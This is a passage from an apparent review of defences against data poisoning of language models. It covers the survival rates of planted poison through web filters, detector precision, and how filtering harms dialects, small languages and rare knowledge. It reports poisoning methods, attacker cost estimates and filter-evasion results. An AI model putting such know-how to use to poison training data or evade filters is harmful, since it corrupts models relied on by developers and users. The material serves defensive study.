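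This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment barely changes a page's score. If the 1953 flood page passes without a planted comment, it will probably pass with one. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it each time whether the last version had survived. Survival did not rise significantly, but that may only be because the wording of a comment hardly matters to these filters.

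Across all the steps, a planted comment has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker who wants 250 comments to get through would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The real number could be several times higher, because only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Protections against automated posting, which don't show up in a saved page, would raise it further. The estimate covers only one pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

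Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training. Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages that had passed every filter. Rephrasing removed most of the random characters of a gibberish attack, which survived in 1.2% of documents, but it often preserved false or biased claims. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same with computer code in their study of anti-AI tools. They collected deliberately faulty code from Poison Fountain and ran it through a public code-cleaning pipeline. The pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Human annotators had found errors such as reversed logic in 66.5% of a sample of the poisoned code.

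For ordinary prose, some filters kept a larger share of the poison than of genuine text. The DataComp-LM quality classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but 11.2% of raw English web pages. Much of the poison imitates technical documentation, and the FineWeb pipeline kept 1.6% of those imitations but 0.3% of real technical documentation. A stricter threshold on filters like these could easily remove more genuine specialist text than poison.

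Zhang and colleagues also tested three published sets of poisoned examples, comparing each example with its clean original. For every filter, the acceptance rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. The filters were better at catching the incoherent text produced by tools that trap web crawlers in endless generated pages, but for some of that text, a trivial formatting change raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%.

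### Filters meant to find poison

Tests of dedicated detectors are a fairer guide to what filtering could do. Most of these tests use fine-tuning data, the examples on which a developer trains an existing model further. These datasets contain thousands of examples rather than billions, and often 1% or more are poisoned, so precision is far higher than it would be on a web crawl.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two main filters on fine-tuning data. One looks for words that are unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. The other is a language model that judges which examples are suspicious. Both caught every poisoned example in a set that used a made-up trigger word. The word filter removed none of the clean examples in that set, and the language model removed 6.0% of them.

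Crude poison can be easy to catch in pretraining data too. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted text in the pretraining data of small models so that a dataset's owner could later prove that someone had trained on it. A quality classifier marked all of the planted text as low quality, which is unsurprising because the text was mostly jumbled words and fragments. But they give no false positive rate, so a developer can't tell how much clean text the classifier would also remove. They also propose a limit on perplexity, again without a figure for clean text.

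Draganov and colleagues then tried a subtler kind of poison, made up of short, ordinary-looking answers to general questions. A model trained on them develops a liking for a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The filters caught very little of it:

| Filter | Poison caught, across four targets | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, with an ordinary reference dataset | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
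| Language-model judge that does not know the attack | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Word frequency, with a clean version of the same dataset for reference | 4.3–5.4% | Not reported |
| Language-model judge with a full description of the attack | 1.4–5.8% | Not reported |

The uninformed judge removed a larger share of the clean data than of the poison. Even when given a full description of the attack, including its target, the judge caught at most 5.8% of the poison, which is less than the share of clean data the uninformed judge removed.

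Some of the informed judge's few catches suggest that it might also remove clean text written in British English. While looking for poison that favours the United Kingdom, it removed a list of things people forget when planning a party ("Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords.") and a correct answer about who wrote *Jane Eyre*. Both count as successes because they came from the poisoned dataset, but an innocent British contributor could have written the same words, and the judge would have had no more reason to keep them.

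Filtering did little to reduce the poison's effect on the finished models. After the informed judge had cleaned the pro-British dataset, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers to questions about its favourite country and similar questions, compared with 50% after random deletion of 10% of the examples. The spectral method of Tran and colleagues did no better than random deletion. After either one, GPT-4.1 Mini named the planted favourite in 36% to 78% of answers, depending on the target. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real samples of the poison, which an ordinary defender would not have. It sorted examples into five groups with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, and stopped one of the four attacks.

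Still, this attack may be a poor guide to the danger in pretraining. Every example in the main datasets was poisoned. In a separate test, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000, so success seems to depend on the share of poison rather than the number of poisoned examples. An outsider could hardly supply 40% of a pretraining corpus. However, another fine-tuning experiment gives reason to doubt that poison must always be either conspicuous or plentiful.

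*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) studies poison that makes a model refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group of people. The paper tests a filter that removes the examples with the highest loss. An example's loss measures how badly the model predicts it and is usually the logarithm of its perplexity. In a set of 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, removing the half with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison. Removing half at random would have eliminated about 50%. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to refuse requests during its earlier safety training, so the poisoned examples did not have unusually high loss.

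Furukawa and Oprea (2026) had somewhat better results with a different approach in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. Their poison makes a model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed to its fine-tuning data. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, all on mathematics, and tried ten filter settings: three anomaly detectors, each run on the questions, on the answers and on both together, and a language-model judge.

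The best setting ran one detector on the answers alone. Of the examples it flagged, 36.9% were poisoned (its precision), and it caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples (its recall). Furukawa and Oprea report an F1 score of 0.378 for this setting. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. No other setting scored above 0.14, and five of the ten caught no poisoned examples. The language-model judge had a precision of 1.7%, slightly worse than picking examples at random.

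The detector's precision of 36.9% depends on poison making up about 2% of the data. Judging from the reported figures, it removed roughly 1.3% of the clean examples. At the same rates, in a dataset of a billion documents with 250 poisoned, it would catch 97 of the poisoned documents and remove 13 million clean ones, a precision of about 0.0007%. It might do worse in practice, because Furukawa and Oprea set its threshold using the true share of poison, which a developer would not know.

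Filters that check whether text is correct, rather than looking for anomalies, can also flag clean text. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version on code, flagging the names of functions and other program parts that did not appear in a large reference collection. The check wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in code it had not seen before. It cannot distinguish a real name missing from the collection from an invented one, so filtering this way can remove rare but correct knowledge.

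They also gave six language models the instructions that human annotators had used to find errors in Poison Foun­tain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best model's agreement with the humans was 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. Three of the models estimated the overall share of faulty documents about right, but a filter has to identify the individual documents, and these models picked different ones from the humans.

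### High recall on captioned images

The best broad result comes from image-text data, which pairs pictures with captions or other writing. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares each pair with similar pictures and similar texts elsewhere in the corpus and looks for suspicious patterns. The filter sets how much to remove, and users don't need to know how much poison there is. The paper tests it on 19 attack set-ups. Eight involve pretraining, nine involve fine-tuning, and two involve the transfer of image encoders, the part of a model that processes pictures.

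On average, the filter removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. The filter with the next highest recall removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean pairs. For each individual attack, the first filter removed at least 90% of the poison and between 0% and 16.2% of the clean pairs.

Li and colleagues also ran the filter on corpora with no poison, so everything it removed was clean. It removed 5–10% of each single-source corpus and 20% of a corpus that mixed sources. A web crawl is far more mixed than any of these, so a similar filter for text might remove more, though nobody has tested that. In their ethics statement, Li and colleagues warn that removing more from some sources than from others could change the make-up of the remaining data.

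The filter also missed the poison in one attack at all four rates the team tried below 5%. The share of poison in the billion-document example is 200,000 times lower than 5%. Attackers who knew how the filter worked could also evade it. They reduced recall on one attack from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack remained partly effective.

Removing most of the poison did not always help. The filter removed 91.3% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time after filtering, compared with 93.1% before. The attacker had planted more poison than the attack needed, so the remaining 8.7% was enough. In a separate check, removing all the poison lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

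The ratio of recall to clean removal puts these tests on a common scale:

| Test | Stage | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues, pages with comments | Pretraining pipeline | 94.5% | 92.8% | 1.02 |
| Zhang and colleagues, code | Pretraining pipeline | 6.4% | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| Draganov and colleagues, made-up trigger, language-model judge | Fine-tuning | 100% | 6.0% | 17 |
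| Draganov and colleagues, subtle poison, ordinary word filter | Fine-tuning | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | 1.1–1.4 |
| Al Mamun and colleagues, high-loss half | Fine-tuning | 48% | 50% | 0.96 |
| Furukawa and Oprea, best setting | Fine-tuning | 38.8% | about 1.3% | about 30 |
| Li and colleagues, average | Image-text, mixed stages | 98.4% | 5.4% | 18 |

The highest ratio in the table is about 30, but a filter would need a ratio of about 4 million for half of what it removes from the billion-document corpus to be poison. The word filter that removed no clean examples in the made-up-trigger test might have a much higher ratio than 30, but the test was too small to show that. To be reasonably sure that a filter removes fewer than one in 4 million clean documents, a developer would have to run it on about 12 million clean documents and see it remove none.

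### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that pretrains a language model on text filtered to remove poison and then measures what the model loses in dialects, specialist knowledge or range of views. The tests above count removed examples, and some also check whether the attack still works or whether the model still does well on general tasks. None breaks down its false positives by dialect or viewpoint.

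The nearest equivalent is a medical filter in *DETER* (2026), a paper on keeping unwanted knowledge out of models. The team used a classifier to score every document in a corpus for medical content, then removed the highest-scoring ones until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone, and pretrained models on the rest. On test data, this threshold caught 99% of medical documents with a precision of 0.45, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not medical.

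The team accepted that loss because a more balanced threshold, the one with the best F1 score, would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. Shilov and others had earlier found that a model quickly gets better at a subject when even a few documents on it get past the filter. *DETER* also cites Rathi and Radford, who found that even a weak classifier can filter effectively if the developer accepts low precision and has enough computing power, though the model then does worse in general.

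A developer worried about poison has the same reason to favour recall over precision, but poison is harder to filter than medical text. It has no distinctive vocabulary as medical text does, and it is extremely rare, while medical text is common on the web. A poison filter with the same recall would therefore probably have to remove much more clean text.

The team measured how much general ability the filtered models had lost by testing them on educational web pages that had themselves passed the filter. This test can check whether a model still handles the remaining subjects, but it cannot show harm to the kinds of text that the filter wrongly removed. If an anti-poisoning filter deleted every page in a dialect, the test pages would contain none of that dialect either, and the model could still get a perfect score. To find such losses, researchers would have to set aside test documents before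 filtering and record the language variety, subject and viewpoint of each.

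## Which dialects and languages do filters remove?

Researchers have measured losses by dialect and language only for filters built to remove offensive, low-quality or foreign-language text, not to catch poison. Their results still show what happens when a developer tightens an ordinary filtering pipeline.

### A list of banned words

The best-known figures concern C4, a corpus of English web pages that Google researchers made from a Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. One of its filters deleted every page that contained even one word from a public list of obscene and offensive words. The list's compilers had wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, where wrongly blocking a harmless word does little damage.

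Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The loss also depended heavily on the variety of English:

| Variety, as inferred by a classifier | Documents removed | Share of the finished corpus |
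|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Many African Americans and some other people speak African American English, which has its own rules of grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, not that he is driving now.

Part of the gap probably comes from words whose meaning depends on the speaker. The list includes a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues point out that it is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does, but a word list cannot make that distinction. The list also removed a lot of text that was not obscene. When the team grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, the largely sexual groups made up only 31% of them. Other groups covered science, medicine,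 law and politics.

### How far to trust the dialect labels

Web pages seldom state their author's background, and Dodge and colleagues thought guessing it was neither feasible nor ethical. They estimated the dialect of the text instead, using a 2016 model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, together with census figures on race and ethnicity. Roughly, a word counts towards African American English if it is more common in tweets from areas with many Black residents. The model gives each page a probability for each of the four categories in the table, and the team put the page in the most probable one.

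A model trained on tweets to detect a dialect may do badly on ordinary web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of African American English, all with some background in linguistics or computational linguistics, judged 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model had given a 50–60% probability of being African American English, but in only 23.0% of those to which it had given at least 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or of performers such as Lil Wayne.

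So the 42% is the removal rate for a mixed group of pages, perhaps fewer than half of which contain any African American English. In the same check, the dialect was more common among the texts the blocklist had removed than among those it had kept. If that holds across the corpus, the removal rate for pages that do contain the dialect was higher than 42%.

The counts in *Data Caricatures*, which used the same model, show a slightly smaller loss for the mixed group. The group shrank by 37%, from 447,032 documents to 280,604. The roughly 166,000 lost documents were only about 0.6% of the 30 million that the blocklist removed.

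### How a group's share shrinks

Suppose a dialect makes up a share p of a corpus. A filter removes a fraction a of the dialect's documents and a fraction b of everything else. The dialect's new share is

p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

At the rates from C4, a dialect that starts at 1% of the corpus keeps 58% of its text, while the rest of the corpus keeps about 93.8%. The dialect's share falls to about 0.62%. A second filter with the same rates reduces it to about 0.38%, a third to 0.24%, and a fifth to below 0.1%.

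The share matters because developers usually train on a fixed number of tokens. If they replace the deleted pages with others from the same filtered pool, they train the model on 38% less text in the dialect after one such filter and 62% less after two.

The calculation assumes that each new filter removes as large a share of the remaining dialect pages as the first did. Running the same blocklist twice would remove nothing the second time, and two filters that target the same features will remove many of the same pages. But a pipeline usually combines different kinds of filters. C4 also kept only pages that a language identifier gave at least a 99% probability of being in English. Such tools are less accurate on non-standard English, so a dialect page that passes the blocklist may still be removed.

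### Sixteen newer filters

Later pipelines rely less on word lists and more on trained classifiers. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 automatic filters that developers had used or tried out for pretraining corpora:

| Kind of filter | Number tested | What raises a page's score |
|---|---|---|
| Language identifier | 1 | Looking like English |
| Toxicity classifier | 1 | Not resembling comments that people have labelled toxic |
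| Perplexity filter | 1 | Being predictable to a small model trained on Wikipedia |
| Reference classifiers | 7 | Resembling Wikipedia, books, popular links or chatbot answers |
| Language-model ratings, or classifiers trained on them | 6 | Educational value and other qualities named in a prompt |

In the first experiment, the team took equal numbers of African American and White-aligned texts from RedPajama-v2, a large, lightly filtered pool of web pages. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier, gave the African American texts a lower average score than the White-aligned texts.

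Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that use Wikipedia as a model of good text. This is surprising because dialect words are rare in Wikipedia and should lower a page's score. One possible explanation is that many of the texts were not in the dialect. The team selected texts to which the dialect model gave a probability of at least 80%, but the native speakers had found dialect features in under a third of such texts in C4. A list of rappers and song titles, for example, might well resemble a Wikipedia article about music.

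The experiment also compared average scores without applying any cut-offs, so it doesn't show how much dialect any of the filters would delete. The African American texts were about a third shorter, which could lower their scores on any filter that favors longer texts. The result is still good evidence that most filters score African American texts lower.

The second experiment used African American English from known sources: interview transcripts, tweets, and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews above both other sources, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. The interviews' ranking is encouraging in one respect, because they are the closest of the three to everyday speech. But such transcripts are scarce online, so a filter that favours them can keep only a few.

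*Data Caricatures* also measured the share of African American English in 12 public corpora. The highest was 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2. FineWeb had about 0.03%, and FineWeb-Edu, which contains the pages developers selected from FineWeb as the most educational, had 0.0009%. The dialect model's errors affect all these numbers, but they are unlikely to explain a roughly thirtyfold difference between FineWeb and a selection of its own pages.

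### Spam, lyrics and caricature

Some of the deleted text is no loss. A page of search terms teaches a model nothing about how anyone speaks, and a parody of Black speech may teach it something false. In *Data Caricatures*, native speakers judged a larger share of texts to be stereotyped, or inappropriate for a model to produce, in the version of C4 without the blocklist than in the version with it. To that extent the blocklist worked, and a model's Black users may be better off.

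The surviving text was also unrepresentative of the dialect. The annotators thought that 51% of the surviving texts with dialect features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human. Others were marketing posts ("Ball out by clicking the link below") or forum posts that overused dialect features. About 12% of the surviving documents that the dialect model had picked out shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk to a chatbot in the style of a rap song.

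The annotators judged 28.9% of the surviving texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% stereotyped. Some writers had evaded the blocklist by replacing letters with asterisks. However, the three annotators, all native speakers with relevant training, hardly agreed on which texts were inappropriate, and their agreement on stereotyping was no better than chance. This makes caricatures hard to filter out, because a classifier trained on such judgements would have little to learn from.

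Some evidence suggests that caricature reaches the models' output. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared how models and people use the dialect and found that the models repeated stereotypes about African Americans. They call for more diverse training data. Their findings are consistent with models learning from lyrics and imitations, but they did not trace the stereotypes to particular documents.

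The reply is therefore right about many individual pages, but it is a weaker defence of filtering in general, because deleting bad imitations does not add the ordinary speech that is missing.

### School newspapers

A filter can also favour some writers over others when they all write more or less standard English. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. The filter is a reference classifier whose good examples are Wikipedia, books and popular web articles. They ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, and could match the articles to public data on each school and its surroundings.

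The score is the filter's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the probability that a text is high quality. Across the 968 schools with sufficient data, a regression gave these differences in a newspaper's average score, with the other factors held constant:

| Difference between schools | Effect on average score |
|---|---|
| Wholly rural county instead of wholly urban | −6.9 points |
| 17 points more adults with a degree | +1 point |
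| Median home value twice as high | +1 point |
| Four times as many students | about +1 point |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but they often occur together. For example, one public school might have 250 students and be in a wholly rural county where 15% of adults have a degree and the median home costs $100,000. Another might have 2,000 students and be in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have a degree and the median home costs $400,000. Together, these effects would put the rural school's newspaper about 13 points below the urban school's.

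All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter has a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about food scored about 35 points lower than those about Donald Trump and the presidential election, and about 25 points lower than those about sports. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The comparison of schools did not control for subject, so rural schools' lower scores may partly reflect what their students write about rather than how they write.

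*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a bias similar to the penalty for "I" and "you". It says that a perplexity filter fitted to Wikipedia mostly keeps Standard American English written in the third person and in a neutral, semi-formal style. Either filter would disadvantage a student's first-person account of a flood in her street.

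Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in the filter's scores between news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. A false story in a professional news style scores about as well as a true one, and a rural school newspaper scores lower than both. A developer worried about poison might have accepted this bias if the filter had favoured reliable writing.

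### Why language identifiers fail on small languages

For languages other than English, the first filter is usually a language identifier. Most identifiers that developers run on web crawls are fastText models, like many quality filters, but they also use short letter sequences and give a probability for each language they cover. They work well on long passages of standard prose in well-documented languages, but can fail in several ways on other text.

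In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) found that names, dates and foreign phrases caused many of the language identification errors on Norwegian web text. A name like "Georg Johannes Toft" could appear in any language that uses the Latin alphabet, and a short line may contain nothing else.

A page may mix languages, for example by switching halfway through or by having a menu in English and an article in another language. Some mixing or misidentification is normal even in widely used languages. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a paper on a large multilingual corpus, the language identifier assigned 94% of the segments in English documents to English, but only 86% of those in German documents to German.

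*Colloquial text.* Fedorova and colleagues gave their language identifier an extra label, "not-a-language", to catch computer code and broken characters. When they tested it on speeches from Balkan parliaments, long, run-on sentences with little punctuation and very colloquial wording accounted for 22.5% of the errors they examined. The identifier usually mislabelled these sentences as "not-a-language". The researchers saw the same problem with Venetian, a regional language of Italy.

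*Languages the identifier does not cover.* An identifier has to give each text one of its labels, even if it has none for the text's language. An earlier version of the identifier had no label for Francoprovençal, spoken around the western Alps, and classified it as Ligurian. It recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic script, although many Serbs write in Latin script. Annotators who checked the "Bosnian" part of the resulting corpus found that half of it was Serbian.

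Text in a very small language can be mislabelled as many different languages. *ConLID* (2025) reports that its identifier mistook Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, for 15 others. Across the small languages it studied, most errors labelled the text as a larger language. Such text may stay in the crawl but end up in the wrong language's corpus, where it looks like noise to every later filter.

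The usual benchmarks miss much of this because they consist of clean, professionally translated sentences. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties, then tested eight language identifiers on it. Six had an average F1 score between 0.58 and 0.73, counting only the languages each one covers. GlotLID, the identifier with the widest coverage, scored 0.97 on the best-known clean benchmark and 0.69 on the web text. The two tests contain different sets of languages, so the messiness of web text doesn't explain all of that drop.

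Ortiz Suarez and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training data. For many small languages the only available text is religious, so an identifier trained on scripture has to recognise very different writing, such as posts on a football forum. Their own test may overestimate how well identifiers work, because they had to use existing identifiers to find text for the annotators, and so missed pages that no identifier recognised.

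### What multilingual corpora do about thresholds

Language identification tools usually assign a lower probability to text in a small language with a close relative than to text in a large, distinctive language. A single cut-off for all languages therefore deletes a larger share of the text in these small languages. Older multilingual corpora still used a single cut-off, such as 70% for mC4 and 50% for CC-100.

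Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, set a separate threshold for each of more than a thousand languages. They first trained small models on text filtered at different thresholds, for nine languages, and looked at which models did best. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, and Swahili with one around 0.3. They then chose a formula that came close to these results:

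threshold = median score − standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

If most pages in a language score around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is 0.85. For a second language with a median of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold is 0.35. A general cut-off of 0.7 would delete more than half of the second language's pages.

Even at a low threshold of about 0.3, the filter removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili, and the model trained on the remainder did better than those trained on more. Much of what an identifier labels as a small language is really something else, for the same reason that most documents a poison filter removes are clean: the target is rare, so even a small error rate on everything else produces many false matches. Fedorova and colleagues cite an identifier with a median F1 score of 98% on a benchmark, but the single-language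 corpora it produced from a real crawl had a median precision of 5%.

Penedo and colleagues dealt with this by listing words that are common in one language and rare in others. They deleted documents containing none of the listed words from languages where such documents made up more than 10% of the total, which was about a third of the roughly 1,900 languages. The lists were too strict for some languages, such as pidgins that share most of their words with English, so the team kept pages whose web address pointed to the right language or country. In a manual check of three languages, precision had improved by almost 30% for some.

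The corpora that remain after filtering are often very narrow. In 70% of the 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues attribute this partly to the text used to train the language identifier and partly to how little else exists online in these languages. The narrowness also makes the data for these languages easier to poison, since an attacker needs to reach only a few sources.

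The HPLT project, which builds multilingual corpora with European Union funding, used a stricter rule for its 4.0 release, keeping a language label only if two identifiers agreed on it. This gave the fewest false positives on general benchmarks, but Fedorova and colleagues show that it can also discard much of the text in some languages. On a test of three regional languages of Italy, the false positive rate fell from about 1% to 0.4%, but the rule discarded 45% of the Venetian samples. It left the other two languages almost unchanged. On a set of Twitter users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two identifiers never agreed, so the rule would have discarded all of them.

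These results suggest that a rule like this would remove informal writing in closely related languages long before it removed poison in fluent English. A developer who wants security might still find the rule attractive, because a page that confuses two identifiers looks suspicious.

Quality filters sometimes remove more text than language identification does. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) combined existing collections of Somali text and cleaned them again. A new language check removed 0.21% of the documents that reached it, while the quality filter removed 15%. The collections had already been through language identification, so the 0.21% does not include any Somali pages that earlier checks had wrongly removed.

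### Do speakers get a worse model?

Dodge and colleagues predicted that deleting a group's text would make models work poorly for that group. They did not test this, and the evidence since then is mostly indirect.

It is fairly clear that models do worse in African American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models the same problems in mathematics, logic, algorithms and planning in two versions, one of them in African American English. Across nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower on that version. Random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.23 points. Yang also found a gap in larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

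As in the earlier comparisons of tweets, the dialect versions had higher perplexity, here about 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the standard versions. This could create a feedback loop. If a model trained on little dialect text assigns it high perplexity, and a developer uses those scores to filter the next corpus, the next model will be trained on even less of it.

Yang also measured how similarly standard and dialect text affect a model during training. Each document changes the model's parameters in some direction, and Yang compared these directions on a scale where 1 means identical. Two unrelated documents in standard English scored 0.57 on average, but the standard and dialect versions of the same problem scored only 0.35, about the same as when Yang randomly deleted 15% of the letters. If filters remove dialect text, standard text may therefore make up for less of the loss than the shared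 meaning would suggest.

None of this shows that filtering caused the gap. Yang trained no models and says that the experiments cannot identify when the gap arises. Later stages of training may contribute to it. The reward models that developers use in post-training to score a model's answers also scored the two dialects differently, though they gave higher scores to standard English on some tasks and to the dialect on others.

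Models also seldom write in African American English. De Timmerman and Demeester (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini continue 100 excerpts from real conversations. Both models used less of the dialect than the human speakers did. De Timmerman and Demeester argue for fixing this through pretraining and alignment data. But speakers may care less about whether a model writes in the dialect than about whether it understands them. *Data Caricatures* cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English.

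But there is direct evidence that filtering can help a language's speakers as a whole. Penedo and colleagues trained models on text from before and after each step of their pipeline, and the filtering step improved average test scores in all nine languages. Their finished corpus also produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. These tests cover reading comprehension, general knowledge and similar skills, mostly in a standard form of each language, so a model could improve on them while getting worse at a regional dialect.

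The same design would work for dialects. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the blocklist, so a team could train two otherwise identical models, one on each version, and test both on Yang's paired problems. If the model trained without the blocklist had a smaller performance gap between dialects, that would be the first direct evidence that deleting those pages made models work less well for people who write in the affected dialects.

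## What specialist and rare knowledge is lost?

A model can learn a fact only from pages that contain it. If a filter removes every page about a village's 1953 flood, the model can't learn when the village flooded from the billions of pages that remain. Grammar is less vulnerable, because a model can learn something about a dialect's grammar from any page written in that dialect, whatever its subject. How much factual knowledge is lost depends on which pages the filter removes and how often a model has to encounter a fact before it can recall it.

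### How many documents it takes to learn a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took large sets of quiz questions and counted the relevant documents for each question in the training data of several open models. A document was relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, any document that names both Dante and Florence is relevant.

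BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Its accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about obscure things, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder.

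To check that the documents themselves made the difference, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had few. The first model had already got most of these rare questions wrong, so accuracy on them had little room to fall, and the small change doesn't show that filtering spares rare knowledge.

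These counts probably overstate how many documents a model needs. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 relevant documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses invented facts, so the researchers know exactly how often each one appears. In models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over about the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

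Varied wording also helps a model learn a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught new facts to existing models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, training some on one statement repeated many times and others on varied examples. The models trained on repetition often gave roughly the right answer but failed under strict marking, especially when a question required them to apply the fact or combine it with something else. If pretraining works the same way, a developer cannot fully replace ten deleted pages about the flood by showing the model the surviving page ten times.

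Models don't learn a fact after a fixed number of documents. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which each exposure to a fictional fact added a little knowledge, which then faded unless the fact came up again. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learned some facts with ten mentions or fewer and forgot some with more than a thousand. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures learning by plotting recall against the number of encounters.

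Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted such a curve to newer models. They tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly publications, using more than 8,900 references, and found a relationship that one can write as

recall = S(a × log(model size) + b × log(topic frequency) + c)

S is an S-shaped function, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The constants a, b and c are fitted to the data. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families.

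If a filter halves the text on a topic, the sum inside the brackets falls by b × log 2, whether the topic had a million documents or a hundred. The effect on recall depends on where the topic lies on the curve, and is largest in the middle. Very common topics lose almost nothing because they are on the flat top. Very obscure ones are on the flat bottom, where the model recalls little to begin with, as with the rare questions in the C4 experiment.

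A larger model learns more about every topic, including some obscure ones that a smaller model barely learns. Deleting the same data could therefore remove more knowledge from a large current model than it did from the 4.8-billion-parameter one. Even so, the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on rare, specialist and cultural knowledge that have persisted as models have grown.

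### Why a few dozen documents are fragile

Suppose a filter removes 90% of all documents at random, which is not extreme for a web pipeline.

| Documents that state the fact | Expected number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 500 | Practically zero |

Going by the experiment with invented facts, 500 statements are enough for even a small model to learn most of what it can about a fact, while five are close to useless. If a filter removes the same share of the statements about two facts, leaving 500 about one and five about the other, the model loses only the second fact.

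But a real filter tends to give similar pages similar scores, as it does with poison written from one template. If it kept or removed all 50 pages about the flood together, the chance of losing every one would be 90% instead of 0.5%. The actual chance is somewhere in between, and nobody has measured it.

Collecting text from elsewhere may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues took one set of questions and counted the relevant documents for each in five corpora that different teams had assembled. Ranking the questions by these counts gave nearly the same order in every corpus, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others.

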